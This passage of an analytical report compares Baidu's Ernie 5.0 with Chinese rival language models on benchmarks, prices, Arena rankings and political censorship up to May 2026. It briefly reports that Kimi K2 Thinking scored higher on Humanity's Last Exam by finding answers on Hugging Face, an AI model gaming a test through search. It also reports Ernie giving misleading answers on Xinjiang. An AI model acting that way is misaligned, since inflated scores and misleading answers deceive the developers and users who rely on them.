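| Ernie 5.0 (Baidu) | 22 January 2026 | 2.4 trillion / under 72 billion | Closed | $0.85 / $3.40 (preview) | One model for text, images, audio and video |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 22 December 2025 | – | Open | – | Programming and tool use |
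| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion / 37 billion | Open | – | Reasoning, and using tools while reasoning |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Open | $0.60 / $2.50 | Web research and long series of tool calls |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | Over 1 trillion / – | Closed | – | Programming and tool use |

The last column is based on the makers' own pages: Zhipu's model card *GLM-4.7*, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*. The date for GLM-4.7 comes from TestingCatalog (2025), and the size of Kimi K2 Thinking comes from Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a study of how accurately models calculate, gives DeepSeek's size. It appeared a month before the finished DeepSeek-V3.2, so its DeepSeek figures probably describe the experimental version,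 V3.2-Exp.

Ernie 5.0 has more than twice as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking and over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. Its preview cost about 40% more per token than Kimi.

The cost of an answer depends on its length as well as the price per token, and some models write much more than others. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American school students, Kimi K2 Thinking used about 24,000 tokens per problem and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 16,000, according to the paper *DeepSeek-V3.2*. At $2.50 per million tokens, a Kimi answer of that length costs six cents. Baidu published no token counts with Ernie's scores, so Ernie's cost per answer can't be compared with that of the other models.

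Open weights also affect the cost, because companies that run GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 Thinking on their own machines don't pay the maker for each token. Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi sets extra conditions for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

### Where did Ernie beat DeepSeek?

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* compares the finished model with four others on 21 text tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, is the only Chinese rival among them. Ernie scored higher on 13 tests and lower on eight. These ten show the pattern:

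| Test | What it covers | Ernie 5.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 74.01 | 28.02 |
| ChineseSimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 86.03 | 72.37 |
| MultiChallenge | Following instructions through a long conversation | 65.98 | 42.43 |
| Multi-IF | Following instructions over several turns and in several languages | 85.56 | 71.17 |
| ACEBench, English | Calling software tools correctly | 87.70 | 81.40 |
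| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 86.36 | 82.40 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 83.80 | 85.00 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 89.06 | 93.10 |
| HMMT 2025 | Harder contest mathematics | 79.58 | 86.67 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 76.21 | 81.06 |

The 46-point lead on SimpleQA is by far the largest. Ernie also beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 69.33 on that test. A very large model has more room to store facts, so one would expect Ernie's size to help most on SimpleQA. The advantage is smaller in everyday use, because a chatbot with web search can look up facts it hasn't stored.

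Ernie's deficits in mathematics amount to few problems, though they look large in points. AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) have 30 problems each in these tests, so Ernie trailed DeepSeek by about one problem on AIME and two on HMMT.

Ernie may trail DeepSeek on HMMT by more than Baidu's table shows. Baidu ran its tests on its own software, ERNIE-Eval, but six of the DeepSeek scores in its table match DeepSeek's published figures to the decimal, so Baidu probably copied them. Two of the others are lower than DeepSeek's own. Baidu gives DeepSeek 86.67 on HMMT, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 92.5 for the February contest, which would put Ernie almost four problems behind. On LiveCodeBench, Baidu gives DeepSeek 81.06, while DeepSeek's own figure is 83.3.

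Differences in method may explain part of the discrepancy. A score of 86.67 is 26 right answers out of 30, which would fit a single attempt at the contest. Baidu doesn't specify whether it used the February or the November problems. For LiveCodeBench, Baidu included one more month of problems than DeepSeek did.

In Baidu's table, Ernie led DeepSeek on four of the ten tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding. Baidu writes that Ernie "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on most such tests, which overstates its results against DeepSeek. Ernie led DeepSeek on most tests overall because of its scores on factual questions, following instructions and tool use.

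### Did the weakness come from pre-training?

Baidu attributes the weaker contest results to its choice to favour "robust and balanced capability development" over training for competition-style tasks. Its comparison of base models, which have finished pre-training but not post-training, gives some idea of where the gap arose.

That comparison covers 22 tests and includes Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Ernie's base model beat DeepSeek's on all 22 and Kimi's on 19. Kimi was slightly ahead on C-Eval and CMMLU, which consist of Chinese exam questions, and on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. Ernie's biggest leads were again on tests of factual knowledge. On PreciseWikiQA, for example, it scored 74.48, against 61.66 for Kimi and 52.60 for DeepSeek.

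LiveCodeBench is the most useful test here because Baidu ran it at both stages. Before post-training, Ernie led DeepSeek by 31.94 to 24.90. Afterwards, DeepSeek led by 81.06 to 76.21. Ernie also had the better base model on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 73.89 to 65.70. So Baidu seems to have lost its lead during post-training. (The starting point for DeepSeek is approximate, since the base model belongs to the experimental version.)

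DeepSeek's reinforcement learning budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* credits this spending for much of the model's performance. Baidu has not published a comparable figure, so the smaller gain could be due to its priorities, budget or methods.

Ernie may have lost some knowledge during post-training. The base model scored 90.09 on ChineseSimpleQA and the finished model scored 86.03, although Baidu writes that post-training "further improves" its results on factual questions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Baidu gave the base model ten worked examples first.

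### Reading pictures and video

On questions about images and video, Ernie was compared with only one other Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with both in reasoning mode. Ernie scored higher on 16 of 22 tests, but the two models were within half a point of each other on seven of the 22. These included DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, where Ernie led by 0.01 points.

Ernie's clearest win was on VLMsAreBlind, a test of questions about simple shapes, such as how often two lines cross. It scored 91.38, compared with 75.13 for Qwen3-VL. It also led by almost eight points on visual puzzles and by about four on counting objects. Qwen3-VL scored higher on reading values and labels off scientific charts (92.92 to 89.05) and on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures (86.80 to 84.80).

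The largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion parameters, about a tenth of Ernie's total, and its weights are open. For a company that only needs to process documents and pictures, Ernie's lead may be too small to justify depending on a closed model.

When it launched the preview, Baidu promoted documents and charts as the model's strongest area. VentureBeat reported that Baidu's slides showed the model ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three document and chart tests, without full scores. The figures Baidu published in February support this for all three. But on the reasoning questions of CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers, Ernie scored 67.10 and GPT-5 scored 81.10.

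### How did it compare with GLM-4.7, Kimi and Qwen3-Max?

Baidu's comparison of the finished model with others on text tests leaves out GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and all of Alibaba's text models. GLM-4.7 was only six weeks old when Baidu published the comparison. But Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max were both older than DeepSeek-V3.2, which Baidu included, so timing doesn't explain why it omitted them.

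Other companies' scores fill part of the gap. Zhipu's model card covers 17 tests, of which eight also appear in Baidu's table:

| Test | Ernie 5.0 (Baidu's figures) | GLM-4.7 (Zhipu's figures) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Zhipu's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.80 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.36 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.81 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.06 | 95.7 | 94.5 |
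| HMMT 2025 | 79.58 | 97.1 | 89.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.21 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 78.79 | 87.4 | 74.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 64.71 | 66.6 | 62.3 |

(Zhipu's HMMT figures are for the February contest.)

GLM-4.7 beat Ernie on six of the eight tests. Ernie led by only about a point on each of the other two, which were graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions from many fields). Ernie beat Kimi on four tests and trailed it on the other four.

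Three of GLM's leads are too large to dismiss as noise. It solved about five more problems out of 30 on HMMT, and was nine points ahead on LiveCodeBench and seven on AIME. Ernie would still be 14 points behind on HMMT using Zhipu's score of 93.5 for the November contest.

GLM's lead over Ernie on τ²-Bench is less certain, because Zhipu changed the test. A second language model plays the customer and sometimes ends the conversation too soon, so Zhipu added instructions to prevent that in the retail and telecom tasks. It also corrected the airline tasks. These changes may be worth several points, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 85.3 in Zhipu's table and 80.3 in DeepSeek's own. GLM is 2.1 points above the first score and Ernie is 1.5 below the second. Measured this way, the gap between GLM and Ernie shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.6.

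How long a model may think also affects its scores, most of all in mathematics. Zhipu let GLM-4.7 write up to about 131,000 tokens on most tests. Moonshot AI allowed 96,000 thinking tokens for contest mathematics and averaged the scores from 32 attempts at each contest. Baidu states neither a limit nor a number of attempts. The preview could return at most 64,000 tokens, and if that limit still applied, Ernie may have reached it before finishing the hardest problems.

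DeepSeek's variants show how much extra thinking can raise a score. V3.2-Speciale, trained with looser limits on output length, scored 99.2 on HMMT using 27,000 tokens per problem, while V3.2 scored 92.5 using 19,000.

Qwen3-Max is the hardest to compare. Alibaba Cloud reported 100% on AIME and HMMT for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning version that was still in training in September. It could run code and work on several attempts in parallel, both of which raise scores considerably. NVIDIA's developer page *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 99.1% on AIME when it could run Python code, and at 100% in Heavy Mode, which combines eight attempts. Baidu published no scores obtained with these aids.

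Instruct, the version of Qwen3-Max that customers could use in the autumn, did not reason at length before answering. It scored 74.8 on τ²-Bench, the only test it shares with Baidu's table, where Ernie scored 78.79. This comparison is of little use because Ernie does reason before answering.

### Programming and working as an agent

Zhipu designed GLM-4.7 mainly for programming and introduced it as "your new coding partner". Much of the competition in late 2025 was over agents that write software. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and using the results to decide what to do next.

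Companies test this skill with real work. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a bug report from an existing software project and must change the code so the project's tests pass. In Terminal-Bench, it completes tasks by typing commands.

| Test | GLM-4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Qwen3-Max-Instruct | Ernie 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.8 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 69.6 | – |
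| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.7 | 70.2 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 35.7 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 33.3 | 35.4 | 30.6 | – | 25 (preview) |

Baidu published no result for Ernie 5.0 on any of these four tests. Ernie's one figure, in the last column, comes from an outside tester. Baidu instead used LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which consist of short, self-contained problems. Ernie scored 94.48 on HumanEval+ and 82.54 on MBPP+, the two easier tests, slightly ahead of DeepSeek. But a model that writes short functions correctly can still fail when working on a project with thousands of files.

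Zhipu's own figures show DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring higher than GLM-4.7 on three of the four tests. The software around the model accounts for some of this. DeepSeek scored 46.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but 39.3 with the standard software, Terminus, and its reasoning mode off. GLM-4.7's page also lists a score of 33.4 from the test's public leaderboard, well below the 41.0 Zhipu reported.

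In December, GLM-4.7 ranked first among Chinese models and first among open models in Code Arena, where people compare programs without knowing which model wrote them, according to Pandaily's *GLM-4.7 Goes Live and Open Source*. Shortly afterward, Ernie led the Chinese models in conversation.

Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot had all worked on preserving a model's reasoning during long tasks. Many earlier models discarded their reasoning after each turn and had to redo it. GLM-4.7 keeps it across the whole conversation when used for programming, a feature that The Decoder's *Zhipu AI challenges Western rivals with low-cost GLM-4.7* singled out. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps it through a series of tool calls and drops it when the user sends a new message. Moonshot says Kimi K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without help.

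Baidu did publish scores for other kinds of agent work. Ernie beat DeepSeek on four of six tests: BFCL and the English and Chinese versions of ACEBench, which all test tool calls, and SpreadSheetBench, which tests spreadsheet editing. DeepSeek was slightly better at customer service and at web research in Chinese. So Ernie was good at using tools, but it is unclear how well it handled long programming jobs.

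### Why could Ernie be second in mathematics on LMArena?

The Decoder reported that Ernie ranked second in the world in mathematics on LMArena's 15 January leaderboard. No Chinese model ranked above it, but GLM-4.7, Kimi and DeepSeek all did better than Ernie on contest problems. The discrepancy may be due to chance, because the LMArena score was based on very few votes and had a wide margin of error. Both results could also be right, because the tests measure different things.

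A contest problem has one correct answer and is graded only on that answer. LMArena's visitors ask their own questions, many of which are probably much easier. If two models each answer 95% of those easier questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in about 90% of comparisons. The visitor then has to choose on other grounds, such as which explanation is clearer or which model followed the request exactly. Ernie's strength at following instructions would help it in these comparisons.

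On the hard problems of HMMT, a math competition, GLM-4.7 solved 97.1% and Ernie 79.58%. If their mistakes were unrelated, GLM alone would be right on about 20% of the problems and Ernie alone on about 2%. But LMArena's visitors may not be able to tell which answer is correct on such hard problems.

A student who wants a worked explanation may therefore find the voters' ranking more useful, while a researcher with difficult problems may find the contest scores more useful.

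### What did outside testers find?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, examined the November preview in its reasoning mode and describes the model in *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*. Several other sites have republished the company's scores, including Dataconomy, with figures from March 2026, and Opper, both on pages with the same title. Dataconomy dropped some decimal points, so a GPQA score appears as "777%", but Opper's rounded figures make clear that it was 77.7%.

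| Test | Preview (outside test) | Finished model (Baidu's test) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 83.80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.7 | 86.36 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 25.81 |
| AIME 2025 | 85 | 89.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.2 | 76.21 |
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) | 65 | 68.63 |

Baidu's figures are higher on five of the six tests. Some of the difference is surely progress, since Baidu kept working on the model for ten weeks, and some may come from more favourable test conditions. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. Baidu's figure is lower on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that the testers used different sets of problems.

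The difference between Baidu's score on Humanity's Last Exam and the preview's 12.7% matters most for the comparison with Chinese rivals. Baidu's score puts Ernie level with GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek, while the preview scored about half as much as they did.

Two other outside results were poor. The preview scored 6.7% on a test of reasoning over long documents, perhaps because its limit of 128,000 tokens left too little space to reason. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow unusual instructions, it scored 41.4%, far below the 93.35 that Baidu reported for the finished model on IFEval, an older and easier test of following instructions.

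Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an Intelligence Index. The preview scored 29.1 and ranked 105th of 365 models by May 2026, according to Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*. GPT-5.2 had led the index in January with 51. Opper gives 14.3 for the preview, but on another version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* lists no score for the preview on the latest version and notes that it has no public API, so the site can't run newer tests on it.

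Chinese testers provide little more evidence. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the November 2025 general ranking from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 was third and Kimi K2 fifth, both below American models, and Ernie was not in the top five. The Ernie 5.0 preview came out in mid-November, so SuperCLUE may not have tested it in time.

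Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including the Ernie 5.0 preview, on traditional Chinese culture. They asked 629 questions about history, literature, opera and similar subjects, with web search and extended reasoning turned off. Chinese models did better than American ones on average. Kimi K2 answered every multiple-choice and fill-in question correctly and had the best score on the short-answer questions, 82.76%. Ernie did not beat Kimi on any of the three types of question, despite its good results on ChineseSimpleQA.

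The models' results were uneven on two questions from a 2018 university competition. Ernie was one of the five that identified a historical figure from a line of poetry comparing him to two famous generals, while DeepSeek failed to. But Ernie, Kimi and DeepSeek were among the seven that gave wrong answers to a question about the four great tragedies of Yuan dynasty drama. Because the questions date from 2018, some models may have seen them and their answers in training.

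Tests like these can miss faults that users notice immediately, such as the preview repeatedly calling tools against instructions. The developer who reported this had been impressed by the benchmark results before trying the model. Baidu's support account advised rephrasing the prompt because "certain syntax can consistently trigger it", VentureBeat reported. For a company building the model into its own software, such a fault can matter more than a few points on LiveCodeBench.

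### How far should one trust the makers' scores?

A developer's scores for its own model can differ considerably from those of outside testers. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a score of 56.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 15 points below Moonshot's figure of 71.3.

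GPT-5 scored 63.0 in the same evaluation, about 12 points below the figure Zhipu and DeepSeek list for it, so CAISI's set-up was harder on both models, and the lower score for Moonshot's model doesn't mean Moonshot cheated. Moonshot had used its own testing software, with rewritten instructions for the model. The order of the two models stayed the same, but the gap between them grew from about four points to seven.

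A model with web search can also find a test's answers online. Moonshot found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.3 on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and test data, and 44.9 when the site was blocked. Moonshot published the lower score.

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, a week before the Ernie preview. CAISI has not published a similar evaluation of Ernie 5.0. The scores Baidu reported for Ernie could depend as much on the test set-up as Kimi's did.

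### Safety and political censorship

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has no section on safety. Baidu mentions filtering unsafe material out of the training data but describes no tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, or of how easily users can get around its refusals.

The voice tests include one safety score, from AdvBench, which measures the share of harmful spoken requests that a model refuses. Ernie scored 99.23%, which is consistent with four failures in 520 requests. The five rivals scored between 98.46% and 100%, so the test barely distinguishes the models. Its requests are also direct, whereas people who want to misuse a model usually disguise their aim.

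There appears to be no published outside test of Ernie 5.0's safety or political refusals. Its closed weights make such tests harder because researchers can only test the model through Baidu's service.

An earlier test by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, suggests how Ernie and its rivals may handle politics. RSF gave Ernie, DeepSeek and Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 sensitive topics. According to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, all three followed the official line on China's political system and gave no information about the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo. RSF did not name the version of Ernie, but the test seems to date from soon after July 2025, so the version was probably older than 5.0.

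DeepSeek refused to answer most often, and did so openly, while Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers, some of them misleading. Ernie called reports of internment camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang "rumours" spread by forces hostile to China. Users can at least see that a refusal leaves something out, but they may not notice when a fluent answer is false. RSF asked Baidu about its data and moderation and received no answer.

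Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, also found that models from China refused political questions much more often than models from elsewhere.

It is less clear whether asking in another language helps. RSF got almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese, but CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

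The two tests may have measured different layers of censorship. A model can learn to refuse, and the service around it can also censor its answers. RSF saw DeepSeek's chatbot start to write Liu Xiaobo's name in a list of Nobel laureates and then delete the whole answer, which points to a separate filter. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* and note that a model's own refusals may be too unreliable for strict control.

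A company that downloads Kimi or GLM-4.7 can run it without such outside filters, but what the model learned in training remains. With Ernie 5.0, Baidu keeps control of both the filters and the trained model.

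## How did the order among the Chinese labs change by May 2026?

Ernie 5.0 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on LMArena for about a month. Zhipu's GLM-5 matched it on 11 February 2026 and may have narrowly passed it. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 clearly passed it within days. By 8 April, Ernie was 28th in the world, according to MUFG.

Baidu's rivals were releasing models quickly. Ernie 5.0 joined the text ranking on 14 January, and a preview of its successor, Ernie 5.1, followed on 29 April. In those 15 weeks, Arena (LMArena's new name) added at least 23 models and variants from nine other Chinese companies, or about three every two weeks.

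### Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in late January

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, five days after Baidu released Ernie 5.0. Moonshot built it from the text-only base model of Kimi K2, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. The company added an image encoder and trained the combined model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images.

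Baidu had criticised this general approach of adding other media to a finished text model. But Kimi K2.5 scored 78.5% on MMMU-Pro, the test of university-level questions with images, according to Moonshot's launch post (reproduced in SQ Magazine, 2026). Baidu had reported 68.63% for Ernie 5.0. Each company tested its own model, but the ten-point gap is large and suggests that a model can learn to read pictures well without training on them from the start. This finding doesn't extend to generating pictures or speech, since Kimi K2.5 answers only in text.

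The main new feature of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was its ability to split a job among subagents, copies of the model that work on the parts at the same time. Moonshot trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for creating subagents as well as for solving the problem. In one example, a user asks for the three most popular YouTube channels in each of 100 fields, and the model creates a subagent for each field and combines their findings. This can save a lot of time when the parts are independent, but much less when each step depends on the one before.

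Outside tests supported Moonshot's focus on agents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) ranked Moonshot's model first among open-weight models. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work such as preparing presentations, only models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better. Kimi K2.5 was well ahead of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and also beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Also in late January, Alibaba released the finished Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that was still in training in September, when the company reported perfect scores in contest mathematics. Arena's changelog has no text entry for the model between January and April, so the votes can't show whether it was ahead of Ernie.

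### Three releases before the Lunar New Year

Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba all released major models in the week before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February.

Zhipu went first, releasing GLM-5 on 11 February. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 each had 355 billion, with 32 billion active. Zhipu also increased the pre-training data from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. That was up from 73.8% for GLM-4.7 and one point above Kimi K2.5.

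Zhipu designed GLM-5 for long jobs, such as building or reorganising a whole program. The model can read up to 200,000 tokens and write up to 128,000, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, another DeepLearning.AI item. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models on its Intelligence Index, replacing Kimi K2.5, which had led for only 15 days.

ByteDance followed on 14 February with Seed 2.0, the family of models behind its Doubao chatbot. It includes three general models of different sizes and one for programming, all with closed weights. According to ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), customers mostly used the company's models to process complicated documents and charts, so it concentrated on reading documents and following multi-step instructions.

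ByteDance had also noticed that models could solve very hard contest problems but still failed to build a small working app in one go. Its Seed 2.0 Pro scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*. But ByteDance admitted that the model still trailed the world's best models on some difficult tests, even though it had improved at writing complete programs.

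Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was much smaller than the others, with 397 billion parameters in its open version, of which it uses 17 billion for each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the open version to 13 February and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the version on Alibaba's own servers, to 16 February. Qwen 3.5 Plus and GLM-5 both scored 147 on Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests.

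The models with equal scores have different strengths. On Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business, GLM-5 finished with $4,432 and Qwen 3.5 Plus with $1. Qwen 3.5 Plus answered only 25% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, while Baidu reported 74% for Ernie 5.0 on the original SimpleQA. The question sets are not identical, but the difference fits the idea that a very large model can store more facts.

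### When did Ernie 5.0 lose its lead?

The table shows when the main rivals joined the text ranking. The last column comes from the copy that CodeSOTA made in March:

| Joined | Model | Early rank | Score in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Ernie-5.0-0110 (Baidu) | 8 | 1,452 ± 5 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | – | 1,453 ± 5 |
| 11 February | GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 11 | 1,455 ± 6 |
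| 15 February | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview (ByteDance) | 6 | 1,462 ± 6 |
| 19 March | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | – | 1,464 ± 9 |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | 14 | – |
| 22 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 24 | – |

GLM-5 was probably already the leading Chinese model on 11 February, though its lead over Ernie would have been far smaller than the margin of error. Arena's announcement, which longform.social (2026) reproduced, gave GLM-5 1,452 points and eleventh place. The seven models that had beaten Ernie in January and two new versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were almost certainly ahead of both, which left only tenth place open above GLM-5. Ernie may have held it, but GPT-5.1 (High) is more likely, because its score in March was three points above Ernie's.

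ByteDance reported that Seed 2.0 ranked sixth on 16 February, when Ernie could have ranked no higher than eleventh. In March, Seed led Ernie by ten points. The combined margin of error was about eight points (√(6² + 5²)), so the lead was probably real, though small.

Ernie had therefore led the Chinese models for 28 to 33 days after joining the ranking, or 20 to 25 days counted from its formal release on 22 January.

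Like Baidu, ByteDance had entered a test version. ByteDance wrote in *Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026) that it was still "experimenting with this model before we finalize". Arena did not add a version called Dola-Seed-2.0-Pro until 6 April. The model that placed sixth in February may therefore not be exactly the one ByteDance's customers were using.

The February announcement also helps estimate Ernie's lead over GLM-4.7 in January. Arena scored GLM-5 11 points higher than GLM-4.7, which puts GLM-4.7 at 1,441. If GLM-4.7's score had hardly changed since January, Ernie had led it by about 19 points. That is more than the roughly 13 points needed for a clear difference, so Ernie probably was the top Chinese model in January.

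Ernie's score then fell from 1,460 to 1,452 as its votes rose from 4,813 to about 19,000. The new score was within the original margin of error, so the first score was probably a little high by chance. By March, the finished version was only two points ahead of the Ernie 5.0 preview, which was still on the list. That was too small a gap to show that the model had improved.

The lower score explains only a small part of Ernie's fall from eighth place to 25th in March. Even with its January score, Ernie would have dropped to 20th, because 12 new models would have ranked above it, ten of them American and two Chinese (Qwen3.5-Max-Preview and Seed 2.0). The same American releases kept every Chinese model out of the top tens that MUFG recorded for February and March.

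### Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 in April

Zhipu improved its position with GLM-5.1, which ranked 14th on 8 April. Two weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which can program for longer without help and coordinate more subagents than K2.5. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model has one trillion parameters and performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max Preview and DeepSeek V4.

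Kimi K2.6 shows how much a model's rank depends on the task. Arena placed it 24th for text but sixth for programming, eighth for questions about documents and 15th for questions about images.

DeepSeek V4 joined the text and programming rankings on 23 April. DeepSeek had not released a major model since V3.2 in December, while its rivals kept releasing new ones. V4 comes in a large version, Pro, and a lighter one, Flash. CAISI, the US government centre that had tested Kimi K2 Thinking, evaluated V4 Pro that month and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

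Baidu regained the lead among Chinese models on 29 April, when its Ernie 5.1 preview entered Arena's text ranking at 13th (Arena, 2026). At least two other companies had held the lead since Ernie 5.0 lost it.

### What were the labs competing on?

The labs were after different customers, so the text ranking captures only part of the competition. Prices and weights show some of the differences. The last column gives the cost of a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens:

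| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 (preview price) | 2.4 trillion / under 72 billion | Closed | $0.85 / $3.40 | 1.2 cents |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Open | $0.60 / $3.00 | 0.9 cents |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion / 40 billion | Open | $1.00 / $3.20 | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion / 17 billion | Open | $0.39 / $2.34 | 0.6 cents |
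| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | Open | $1.74 / $3.48 | 2.1 cents |

The same request would have cost 7.5 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, the leading American model in March.

Qwen3.5 was the most awkward rival for Baidu. Its open version matched Ernie 5.0's score of 1,452 in March, with about a sixth of the parameters and at roughly half the price. Alibaba also released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Ernie could do things that Qwen3.5 could not, such as generate pictures and video. But judging by the votes, a customer who needed only text had little reason to pay more for Ernie.

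Alibaba offered models in many sizes. In early March, Arena added Qwen3.5 models with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters, and a fast version called Flash. Small models like these suit developers who want to run them on their own hardware. Alibaba also made a larger model, Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, but did not release its weights.

Zhipu and Moonshot competed mainly for programmers and for companies that wanted agents. Open weights helped them reach developers who would not send their code to a company in China. However, few developers can run such large models themselves, so many users still pay someone else to run them. GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes as Zhipu released it, which would fill 19 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

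Running an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro can cost much less than the model's high price in the table suggests. An agent sends the same growing conversation back to the model at each step, and DeepSeek can store the part it has already processed and charge only $0.0145 per million tokens to reuse it. Sending a 100,000-token conversation 50 times, or five million input tokens, costs $8.70 at the full price and about seven cents if DeepSeek has already stored all of it. A real job would fall between the two, since each step adds new text.

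ByteDance had the strongest position among ordinary users. Its chatbot, Doubao, had 155 million weekly users in early December, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). The company immediately put Seed 2.0 Pro into the chatbot and offered the models to businesses through its cloud service, Volcano Engine. Their price per token was about a tenth that of comparable leading models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0, positions Pro model against GPT 5.2* (2026). Of Baidu's main rivals, ByteDance was the most like it, with a popular app, a cloud business and closed weights.

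### Share listings and scarce chips

Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January, raising HK$4.17 billion (about $535 million), according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026). MiniMax listed there the same month. Both then faced pressure to show investors progress. Zhipu released GLM-5 five weeks after its listing, and MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 joined Arena's text ranking in February and March.

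Zhipu needed the money because it lost 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) in the first half of 2025, while its revenue for the whole year was only $105 million. At that rate, the proceeds would have lasted less than a year. Its bigger rivals could draw on other businesses, such as advertising at Baidu and online shopping at Alibaba.

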